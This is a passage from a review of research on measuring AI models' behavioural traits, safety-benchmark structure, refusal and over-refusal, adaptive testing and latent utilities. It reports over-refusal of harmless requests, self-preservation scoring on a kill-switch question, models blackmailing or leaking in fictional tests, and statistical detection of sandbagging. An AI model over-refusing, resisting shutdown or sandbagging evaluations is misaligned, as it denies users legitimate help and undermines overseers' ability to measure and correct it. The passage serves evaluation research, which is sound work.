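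Nobody asks the language model about its character in these runs, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't distort the result. But the task and the harness also shape behaviour. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 runs from each of two agent systems that repair software. Carrying out a command or plan made up 29.5% of the labelled actions in one system and 17.3% in the other. That gap may come from the systems' workflows or the particular faults they had to repair, rather than from their language models.

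### From public runs to 79 features

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the language model from its surroundings. They began with the 345,667 public runs from 21 benchmarks. They removed runs that were too short or incomplete, and kept only language models with runs in at least two of 12 task types, such as software engineering, web browsing and dialogue. They took at most 30 runs from each combination of language model, task type and harness, balancing successes and failures where possible. The final sample has 27,803 runs from 80 language models in 50 harnesses.

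Zhao and colleagues had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read every step of the runs, pick out up to three short quotes per step, and give each quote one of ten labels, such as planning, reasoning or executing. The labels come from Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy that Gao and colleagues built from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. Zhao and colleagues calculated 211 features from these labels, including how often each action occurs and which action tends to follow which. Another 107 features describe the language of the runs, with code and file paths removed. These come from LIWC-22, a program that, according to LIWC's *How It Works*, calculates the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns or positive emotion.

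The researchers then had to adjust for task and harness. Suppose language models A and B each complete ten runs. In any harness, A's share of planning is 10 percentage points higher than B's, and harness 2 raises both shares by 20 points.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% (1 run) | 50% (9 runs) | 48% |
| B | 20% (9 runs) | 40% (1 run) | 22% |

The averages differ by 26 points because A mostly ran in harness 2. Comparing the harnesses first and then subtracting the difference would overcorrect, because it would attribute part of A's own tendency to plan to the harness. Runs average 49% in harness 2 and 21% in harness 1, so the harness effect would appear to be 28 points, and A's lead would shrink to 3.6 points.

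Estimating both effects at once avoids this. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues fit

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_h + \gamma_m + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$ and $\mu$ is the overall level. The other terms are the effects of the task type, the harness and the language model, plus a remainder. The researchers subtract $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_h$ and keep the rest. Because the effects simply add up, the equation can't represent a harness that makes one language model plan more and leaves another unchanged. Any such difference stays in the adjusted scores and looks like a general tendency of the language model.

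Three filters then cut the 318 features to 79. The first kept the 179 features whose averages agreed across random halves of each language model's runs on each task type (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7). The second kept the 118 of these that had an average correlation of at least 0.3 between task types, so a language model that scored high on one type tended to score high on others. The third kept the 79 for which at least 10% of the variance was between language models.

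The 10% threshold is lenient. A feature that only just passes has 90% of its variance among runs of the same language model, so its value in a single run is weak evidence of which language model produced that run. Each language model's averages are far more stable, since the models have nearly 350 runs each on average. The 239 features that failed the threshold, which were most of those the researchers measured, did not behave like traits.

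### Six factors

The researchers analysed the 31 remaining action features and the 48 remaining language features separately, so no factor could combine the two. They kept two action factors, which explain 78% of the variance in the action features, and four language factors, which explain 71% in the language features. To check stability, they repeated the whole analysis, leaving out one task type each time. The table gives the average congruence between the original loadings and those from the repeats.

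| Factor | Variance | What high scorers do | Congruence | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 43% | state the next move at most steps | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | 35% | analyse each result before acting | 0.99 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | 28% | write full sentences instead of terse notes | 0.97 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | 19% | write "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | 0.97 | −0.68 |
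| Energetic | 17% | narrate their checks, as in "let me check" | 0.93 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | 7% | use many negations and words like "always" | 0.91 | −0.06 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores highest on the planful factor. GPT-5.1 scores lowest, and in one example it ran long batches of commands with little stated planning in between.

The two action factors reappeared in all 12 repeats. The absolutist factor was less reliable. Its congruence was 0.61 when the researchers left out software engineering, and it had no counterpart when they left out dialogue. The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because leaving out one task type never removes all the runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0. This benchmark of command-line tasks supplies 14,296 of the 27,803 runs, spread over six task types.

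The published scores list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a date in its name and once without. The two entries appear to be the same language model, so comparing them tests how reliable the scores are. On the first five factors in the table, the entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. Two randomly chosen language models would differ by about 1.1 on average if the scores were normally distributed, so these factors carry information about the language model, but a small difference between two scores means little. On the absolutist factor, the two entries differ by 3.0 standard deviations.

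The variance shares are harder to interpret because many of the features overlap. Nineteen of the 31 action features measure how often planning or reasoning occurs, either in the whole run, in one third of it or after some other action. If a language model plans in 70% of its steps regardless of what came before, it will plan after 70% of its evaluations and the same share of its reflections and decisions. A single tendency therefore makes several features rise and fall together.

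The language features have the same problem. LIWC arranges many of its categories in a hierarchy, so the word "we" counts as a personal pronoun, a pronoun and a function word. LIWC also calculates its summary scores, such as "clout", from its other measures. Features related by construction violate local independence, so the figures of 78% and 71% are weak evidence that distinct behaviours go together.

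### Whether self-reports match behaviour

Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors with the language models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The 30 correlations had an average absolute value of 0.11. Three had p-values below 0.05, but none survived a correction for the number of tests. The researchers judged that four of the factors correspond to a Big Five trait. Planful had a correlation of 0.12 with conscientiousness, and energetic had a correlation of 0.07 with extraversion. Responsible had a correlation of −0.20 with agreeableness, the opposite of the expected direction. Deliberate, which they also matched with conscientiousness, had a correlation no higher than planful's. They cite a typical correlation of about 0.30 between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour.

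The failure to remain significant after correction proves little. The p-values imply that about 65 language models had both kinds of score, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.38 to remain significant, and a true correlation of 0.30 would usually fall short. The 95% interval for the correlation between planful and conscientiousness, about −0.13 to 0.35, includes the human figure.

The averages are more informative. If the factors and the questionnaire scores were unrelated, chance would produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.10, almost exactly what the researchers found. The four matched pairs average at most 0.03 when the signs are kept, which would be surprising if all four had true correlations near 0.30.

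But 0.30 may be too high a benchmark for the language factors. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples totalling 85,724 people to measure how the Big Five relate to LIWC word categories. The strongest correlations with self-reported traits were only 0.08 to 0.14. Compared with those figures, a correlation of 0.07 between energetic language and extraversion isn't unusually low. Word use correlated more strongly with other people's ratings of the writer, at 0.18 to 0.39. The language factors might therefore better predict the impression an agent makes on its users, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure.

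Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) also looked for the gap, using tasks designed for the purpose. In *The Personality Illusion*, they gave 12 instruction-tuned language models two questionnaires and a set of behavioural tasks from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would change its answer. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

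Part of this analysis provides little evidence about stable traits. Han and colleagues fitted separate regressions for individual language models. Within a single model, the only differences are between repeated answers under varied prompts and temperatures, and these may be mostly noise, as with the repeated runs of GPT-4 on the HEXACO-60.

The persona experiment is more direct. Adding a description of an agreeable character to the prompt strongly raised self-reported agreeableness. With one prompting method, a rise of one standard deviation in that score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50, while the same rise in deferring to the user's opinion multiplied them by 1.03. Another prompting method had a significant effect on deference, but it was much smaller than the effect on self-report. A persona can therefore change how a language model describes itself without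 much change in this behaviour. Whether the description is then wrong depends on whether an agreeable assistant should be expected to abandon its moral judgements when a user disagrees, an expectation that comes from studies of people.

All these comparisons use human traits, so the gap could simply mean that the Big Five describe language models badly. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using the five-factor questionnaire built around the ways language models differ. To measure behaviour, Contreras had each of the 25 models answer 20 ordinary user prompts five times. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

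The human raters and the judges agreed moderately well about the language models, with an average correlation of 0.51. Self-report had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The result for guardedness is the clearest, because people rated it most consistently. Their ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, but the correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report placed it far below average in guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation between self-report and human ratings, at 0.40, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity had almost no relationship with the number of words in a response.

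Replacing human traits with ones that suit language models therefore didn't close the gap between self-report and behaviour. But Contreras also found that direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders. If two kinds of self-report don't match each other, at least one won't match behaviour either, so some of the gap may come from the questionnaire format rather than from false self-description.

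Using language models as judges can hide inaccuracy in self-reports. On responsiveness, meaning how well a language model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only the judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations is significant at p = 0.04, but this comes from a single uncorrected test of 25 language models and needs replication.

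### What a factor's name claims

Zhao and colleagues chose their trait names after looking at the loadings, and "responsible" is the most misleading. Its highest loading, 0.92, is for "clout", a LIWC measure intended to indicate status and confidence, followed by references to other people, polite words, words about belonging and the word "we". A polite message that used "we" while offering to delete a user's backups would raise an agent's score. Someone choosing an agent for sensitive work could easily take a high "responsible" score to mean that the agent will act responsibly.

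The names of the other language factors need similar care. "Talkative" describes sentence form, so a language model can score high on it while writing very little.

Runs do contain better evidence of responsibility. In a small sample of one agent's attempts to repair software, Gao and colleagues looked for cases where it recognised the limits of what it could know or check but submitted its work anyway. They found this in 4 of 16 failed attempts and 1 of 16 successful ones. The sample is too small to establish a link with failure, but indicators like this one at least measure conduct. If high scorers on the "responsible" factor also tested their work more often and stayed within their permissions, the name would be easier to defend.

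The names "planful" and "deliberate" match their features more closely, but those features depend on GPT-OSS-120B's labels. Zhao and colleagues compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 over all the labels, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The person found planning in 11 steps and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 22, and the kappa implies that both found it in only seven. For reasoning, the counts were 8 and 18, and the kappa implies that both found it in four.

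Gao and colleagues had reported much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.74 between a language model and a person for the ten main actions. But that test used sentences from research papers, which are tidier than the text of a real run.

Over hundreds of runs, random labelling errors largely cancel out but systematic ones remain. If GPT-OSS-120B tends to label phrases such as "I will now" as planning, a language model that often uses them will seem to plan a lot, however it organises its work. The stability checks can't detect this, because the same errors occur in each half of the data and in every task type. Fifty-six steps are also too few to measure the agreement precisely, so a larger human check would be the most useful addition to this study.

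### Newer language models and ordinary use

Five of the six factors correlate significantly with release date. Newer models score higher on the planful factor and lower on the deliberate, talkative, responsible and energetic factors. Zhao and colleagues think the lower scores probably come from training for agent work, which may reward terse text over conversation.

A change in what the records contain could also explain part of the trend. The researchers analysed each agent's written reasoning together with its messages. Newer language models often reason at length before acting, and this reasoning has little need for "please" and "thanks" because it isn't addressed to anyone. Some developers also withhold the reasoning from the public record, which would make their language models look different. The fall in "responsible" language is not universal, since GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models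 in the sample, scores 0.93 standard deviations above average. Scoring reasoning and messages separately would help to show how much of the trend comes from changes in the records.

Release date may also explain the one apparently useful finding about performance, that language models that plan more completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.38). Newer language models are generally more capable and also plan more, so the correlation could exist even if planning made no difference. The researchers conclude that planning directly aids success, but testing this would require an experiment that changes how much the same language model plans.

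The runs that Zhao and colleagues describe as "real-world" come from public benchmarks, and half use tasks from one command-line benchmark. Most of these tasks have a fixed goal and an automatic score, with no user who might change their mind or object to a risky step. The factors describe how language models differ under those conditions. An agent that rarely writes "you" while compiling software alone may write quite differently when helping someone plan a journey.

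## Evidence from safety tests

Tasks such as compiling software give an agent little reason to refuse, so records of its work seldom show how it handles harmful requests. Safety tests include such requests, and some also check whether a language model tells the truth or gives in to pressure from a user. Combining the results into one safety score makes sense only if safe behaviour is largely one disposition, so that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Two studies published in 2026 looked for such a disposition and reached different conclusions about whether it exists.

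### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored answers to eight benchmarks, using each benchmark's own method, and ran a factor analysis of 134 language models' abilities on them. A single factor accounts for 47% of the variance but fits badly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06) of 0.32. Two factors account for 69% and three for 77%. At least three factors are needed to pass the usual threshold on the comparative fit index (0.97 with three, where 0.95 is acceptable), but the RMSEA is too high for every number of factors they tried.

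| Benchmark | What it tests | Factor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | refusal strictness | language model |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | refusal strictness | fine-tuned language model |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | refusal strictness | language model |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | refusal strictness, reversed | language model |
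| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | truthfulness | text-similarity program |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | truthfulness | classifier |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | contextual harm | string matching |
| Health-ORSC | contextual harm in health requests | contextual harm | string matching |

The refusal factor is the clearest. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Language models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often, a fault known as over-refusal. Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with the truthfulness factor (0.01) but correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm.

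The other two names are harder to justify. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a language model should refuse, yet it helps define the truthfulness factor. AdvBench contains plainly harmful requests, but it falls under "contextual harm" rather than in the same factor as HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the loadings, not validated traits.

### One component in 37 behaviours

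*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 language models on 904 scenarios, many with several turns of conversation. In one scenario, a user wants help with a pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model points this out, the user replies that Uber lost money too, and later claims to have raised $2 million for an earlier company. The model scores well if it maintains its criticism. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and Petrova and Burden averaged the scores for each of 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, privacy protection and power seeking.

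Petrova and Burden call their method factor analysis, but it is principal component analysis (PCA). The first component accounts for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%, and parallel analysis supports only the first. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours are positive, with an average of 0.54. Petrova and Burden interpret the first component as a general alignment factor, similar to general intelligence in people.

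Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that language models with better alignment scores show less self-preservation, but their scoring guide implies the opposite. In the guide's example, a user asks the model whether it would want its kill switch removed, and a score of 5 means that the model clearly supports keeping the switch. If the other self-preservation scenarios are scored the same way, the negative loading means that models that score well on other behaviours support human control slightly less.

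The loading is too small to support either interpretation. With 24 language models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.113 runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so self-preservation may be unrelated to the other behaviours. The kill-switch question also asks what the language model would want, so it is closer to a questionnaire item than to a test of behaviour.

### Why the results differ

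Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. None of the 37 behaviours measures over-refusal, which is how often a language model refuses harmless requests, although the judge could take marks off for an unhelpful answer. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, five benchmarks about harm have an average correlation of 0.57, close to the 0.54 that Petrova and Burden found. Across all eight benchmarks, the average is 0.10. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues might well have reported a general factor too if they had used only the five about harm. The choice of tests also affects the result in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which reports a single dominant factor within one set of harmful requests.

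The sample is also small. In a random table with 24 rows and 37 columns, the first component can explain 14% of the variance by chance, so a real second factor would have to be large to stand out. The 24 language models come from only nine companies, and models from the same company tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

Some of the correlation may come from how much work each developer puts into safety. A company that trains its language models against flattery will often also train them against deception and privacy leaks. Those behaviours would then correlate across companies even if each depended on a separate part of the training. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. This possibility undermines their suggestion that training on one behaviour may improve others, because comparing language models can't show what would happen if a developer trained on only one behaviour.

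Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how misleading a small sample can be. They compared language models on several safety benchmarks for agents. Among the first seven, models that refused more harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless records as harmless, with a rank correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off between caution and judgement. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

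Parallel analysis of the 18 language models that Wang and colleagues tested supported no factors, and the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. They consider the sample too small for any claim about latent structure. Their benchmarks also test quite different things, such as resisting instructions hidden in a web page or document, and judging whether another agent acted safely.

### Whether scoring creates the factors

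The three factors' grouping of the eight benchmarks in the table matches how the benchmarks are scored, which has nothing to do with safety. The four benchmarks on the refusal factor all use a language model as judge, the two on the contextual harm factor use string matching, and the two on the truthfulness factor use other automatic scorers. A random grouping into sets of four, two and two would match this division about once in 210 times. The match is less striking than that figure suggests, because it counts a classifier and a text-similarity program as the same kind of scorer, but it is still close enough to need an explanation.

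String matching could easily produce a factor that reflects only wording. It usually checks whether an answer contains a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". Suppose two language models each refuse 90% of the harmful requests in each of two benchmarks, but one uses a stock phrase in all of its refusals and the other in half of them. String matching would score them 90% and 45% on both benchmarks, so the scores would correlate even though the models refuse equally often.

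The designs do not settle whether AdvBench and Health-ORSC really share something that HarmBench lacks. One way to find out would be to score the AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge and see whether AdvBench moves to the refusal factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not do this, although it would need no new answers from the 134 language models.

A judge shared by every test could have the opposite effect and make several dispositions look like one. If the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, tends to favour a language model's tone or style, that may raise all 37 of the model's scores. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that the choice of judge accounts for at least as much variance in ratings of how "admirable" a response is as the choice of language model being tested.

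Petrova and Burden compared the scores from their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with those from human raters and two other models. On 50 conversations, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human scores. On about 450 conversations, the correlation was 0.77 with GPT-5.2's scores and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.5 gave higher scores to Claude models, but so did the other two judges, by similar amounts.

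This is good evidence against favouritism towards Claude, but it doesn't show that the general factor would still appear with a different judge. Differences between the language models' overall averages account for only about a tenth of the variance in scores for single conversations. A judge could therefore agree well with people about most conversations and still add a small, consistent bonus for some language models. People and the judge also tended to give different reasons for a low score, and their agreement on which failures had occurred was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

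A better test would use one judge for half of the behaviours and a different judge for the other half. If the two halves still correlated strongly, a single judge's preferences could not be the cause. The 450 conversations that three judges scored are too few for this test, because there is only about one conversation for every two combinations of language model and behaviour.

### How much is capability

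More capable language models might also do better on safety tests because they understand the situation better. A language model that can't follow a long conversation will miss an attempt at manipulation, whatever its dispositions. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their general factor and Epoch's Capabilities Index across the 19 language models that had both scores. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment.

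The estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.4 to 0.9, so the share could be anywhere from 16% to 78%. Errors of measurement in both scores also account for some of the unexplained part. Petrova and Burden did not remove capability and repeat the analysis, as Kearns did with model size for capability tests. But their figures allow a rough estimate of the result. If capability is related to the behaviours only through the general factor, it accounts for about 0.54 × 0.72² = 0.28 of the average correlation. Controlling for it gives

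$$\frac{0.54 - 0.28}{1 - 0.28} \approx 0.36$$

A general factor would probably remain, but a weaker one.

How closely safety results track capability depends heavily on the measure. Wang and colleagues gave language models records of agents at work and asked whether each was safe. The models' accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores. For the safe records alone, the correlation was only 0.16. In fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models behaved somewhat worse (−0.44).

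In some tests, the safety score is a capability score in reverse. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of biology questions relevant to weapons, where wrong answers count as safe. A weak language model gets a high safety score on this set without refusing any questions.

### Too little and too much refusal

More ability is always better on a capability test, but a propensity, which is what a language model tends to do, can be too strong as well as too weak. A model can refuse too often, for example, or too rarely. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which concern what a system would do in various circumstances. They criticise evaluators for often confusing these dispositions with observed performance.

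Suppose a lenient language model refuses 50% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, while a strict one refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 45% of harmless ones. Both average 70% across the two kinds of request, although they would cause different problems in use. A third model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones could refuse 90% of the former and answer 90% of the latter. So language models can differ in at least two ways: how readily they refuse and how well they recognise harm.

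An ordinary ability scale can still fit each benchmark separately, because each benchmark counts only one of the faults. A language model loses marks on HarmBench only for refusing too little, and on OR-Bench-Hard only for refusing too much, so the two benchmarks load on the same factor in opposite directions.

A poorly chosen score can also reward an extreme tendency. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, the test in which language models judge agents' records. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a language model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives

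$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, labelling every record unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 language models scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes an item response model for tendencies that cause errors when they are too weak or too strong. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious respondent takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so only respondents within a certain range of risk aversion choose correctly.

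Each item therefore has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the probability of success is the product of a rising curve and a falling one:

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $a$ sets how steep the curves are, and $A$ rescales the product to reach 1 in the middle of the range. The researchers also make the curves steeper for narrow ranges. For a range from −1 to 1 with an initial slope of 1, the probability is 1 at $\theta = 0$, about 0.57 at either limit and about 0.07 at $\theta = -2$ or $\theta = 2$. If the upper limit is infinite, the falling curve has no effect and the equation becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. Abilities are this special case, because more ability never lowers the probability. Psychologists have long used similar "unfolding" models for attitudes, because people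 may reject a statement for being either too weak or too strong.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote a rubric for each tendency and had GPT-4.1 use it to assign a range to each item, instead of estimating the limits from responses. This avoids the problem of too few respondents, but makes the results depend on how GPT-4.1 interprets the items.

Researchers tested the method on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to push 12 language models to seven levels of each tendency. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimated level followed the requested one closely, with correlations of at least 0.9. This shows that the scale can detect a deliberate change, but a model can pass such a test just by following instructions. In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the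 tendencies help predict performance on six benchmarks they had not designed for this purpose. Adding the tendencies to a capability-based predictor improved its accuracy by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a statistically significant but very small gain.

None of the four tendencies was refusal. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies, including conscientiousness, need for power and Machiavellianism, but not refusal. The researchers generated 8,376 items and had a second language model assign a range to each without seeing the intended one. The second model's range matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The researchers did not use the items to measure any language model.

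Each item in this battery is meant to detect only one of two faults, complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, so a test needs both kinds of item to estimate how strictly a language model refuses. HarmBench already supplies the first kind and OR-Bench-Hard the second. Fitting one statistical model to both sets of responses would give that estimate without treating stricter refusal as better.

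### Short adaptive tests

Safety benchmarks can contain thousands of requests, many of which nearly every language model handles the same way. An adaptive test starts with a guess at the model's trait level and picks the request that is most informative at that level. It then scores the answer, updates the estimate and picks the next request, so a strict model soon gets only requests on which strict models differ.

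Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks. In each trial, they set aside ten language models, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On four of the benchmarks, adaptive tests reached a correlation of 0.90 with 80% to 99.9% fewer items.

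The adaptive test did only as well as random selection on HarmBench and much worse on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.82 at 3,000 items, compared with 0.97 for random selection. Ten language models had been set aside, which left only 19 for estimating the parameters of SafetyBench's 11,435 items. With so few models, many of the items that seemed most informative probably did so by chance.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from ten items. Their estimates had 18–34% less error when the items were chosen adaptively rather than at random. The advantage shrank as tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the study's eight benchmarks.

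Choosing a sensible target mattered more than choosing the items well. With 25 random items, the rank correlation with the average of all eight benchmarks was 0.65. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that it counted refusals as the other refusal tests do, raised the correlation to 0.82. No method of selecting items raised the correlation with the original average by as much. The reversed average is easier to estimate, but it rewards over-refusal, so it measures refusal strictness better than it measures safety.

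Item response theory also separates language models whose scores are close to perfect. On 1,000 hostile prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, and the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues see this as a finer distinction between the models. But a score of 0.999 means a single unsafe response, so the order of the top models depends on a few responses and could change if the researchers ran the test again.

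A short test cannot be more valid than the benchmark it replaces. It is useful because a developer can run it often, for example after each round of training, and use the full benchmark when the result looks odd. The item parameters describe a particular set of language models, so the developer has to re-estimate these parameters as newer models appear.

### Spotting improbable answers

A fitted item response model can also show when a language model's answers are inconsistent with each other. Suppose that, at its estimated trait level, a language model has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. The probability that it passes only the easy item is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that it passes only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both patterns give the same total score, but the second is 81 times less likely.

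Person-fit statistics extend this comparison to a whole test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use $l_z$, which takes the logarithm of the probability of the actual answers, subtracts the value expected at the estimated trait level, and divides the result by the standard deviation. A very low value means the pattern of answers is improbable. In human exams, this can be a sign of cheating or careless answering.

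Researchers used the statistic to look for sandbagging, in which a language model deliberately behaves differently during an evaluation. They created known cases by prompting language models to answer HarmBench differently, and set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 language models without the special prompts. At that threshold, the statistic flagged over 90% of the runs in which the change affected only some answers, but only about a third of those in which it affected all of them, because a consistent change produces a pattern that looks normal for a different trait level.

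Comparing the estimated trait level with an earlier estimate for the same language model caught 84% of the consistent changes. Flagging a run when either check failed caught 94–97% of all the altered runs, but it can produce more false alarms than either check alone. These detection rates are approximate because there were only about 30 runs of each kind.

Even a 10% false-positive rate is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 language models sandbag and the test catches 90% of them. It would flag 45 of the 50 and also 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. Some models would also be more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. For example, a model that is strict about violence and lenient about fraud may have an improbable pattern of answers on a one-factor scale because one factor doesn't describe it well. An auditor should therefore treat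 a flag as a reason to read the answers.

The same researchers also compared answers item by item to check whether an online service still provided the same language model. They collected new answers from 16 services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct language models. One service kept the same model name, but 33.6% of its scored answers on TruthfulQA changed over two months, compared with 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. The comparison couldn't show whether the provider had replaced the weights or changed something else, such as the software that runs them.

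## Evidence from single language models: repeated choices and induced changes

Researchers found most of the factors in capability, questionnaire and safety data by comparing language models with one another. Such a factor describes how models differ across a population, but it need not operate inside any one of them. The table gives made-up warmth and candour scores, each out of 10, for three language models under three prompts.

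| Prompt | Model A (warmth, candour) | Model B (warmth, candour) | Model C (warmth, candour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for blunt criticism | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 8 |
| User asks a neutral question | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
| User asks for comfort | 4, 2 | 6, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Average | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |

Average warmth and average candour have a correlation of 1 across the three language models. Within each model, the correlation across prompts is −1, because candour falls by one point for every point that warmth rises. Pooling all nine pairs of scores gives a correlation of 0.6, which reflects neither pattern.

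A factor analysis of the averages would find one factor behind both traits, perhaps because C's developer worked harder on both. But a user who prompted A to be warmer, expecting more candour as well, would get less candour. Borsboom and his co-authors make the same point about people, that a statistical model of the differences between them does not describe what happens within one person. To find out what happens within a language model, researchers can collect many choices from it, or change it and measure what else changes.

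### Latent utilities

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to place items on a scale using people's choices between pairs of them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each language model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented pairs in both orders, so a language model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time and appears indifferent.

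The statistical model gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the language model values it. The utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. If the variation is normal and independent between outcomes,

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s_{xy}}\right), \qquad s_{xy}^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

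Here $p_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, $s_{xy}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities, and $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the mean utility of $x$ is 1 higher than that of $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses $x$ 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it chooses $x$ 69% of the time. The latent variables belong to outcomes, and all the data come from one language model, so the estimates don't depend on which other models are in the study.

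The method needs many choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used 144 scenarios, which form 10,296 pairs, and reports ten requests per pair, or 102,960 in all. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, so they asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative.

The researchers found that choices became more consistent as language models got larger. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all triples would form cycles. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60%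 of the time.

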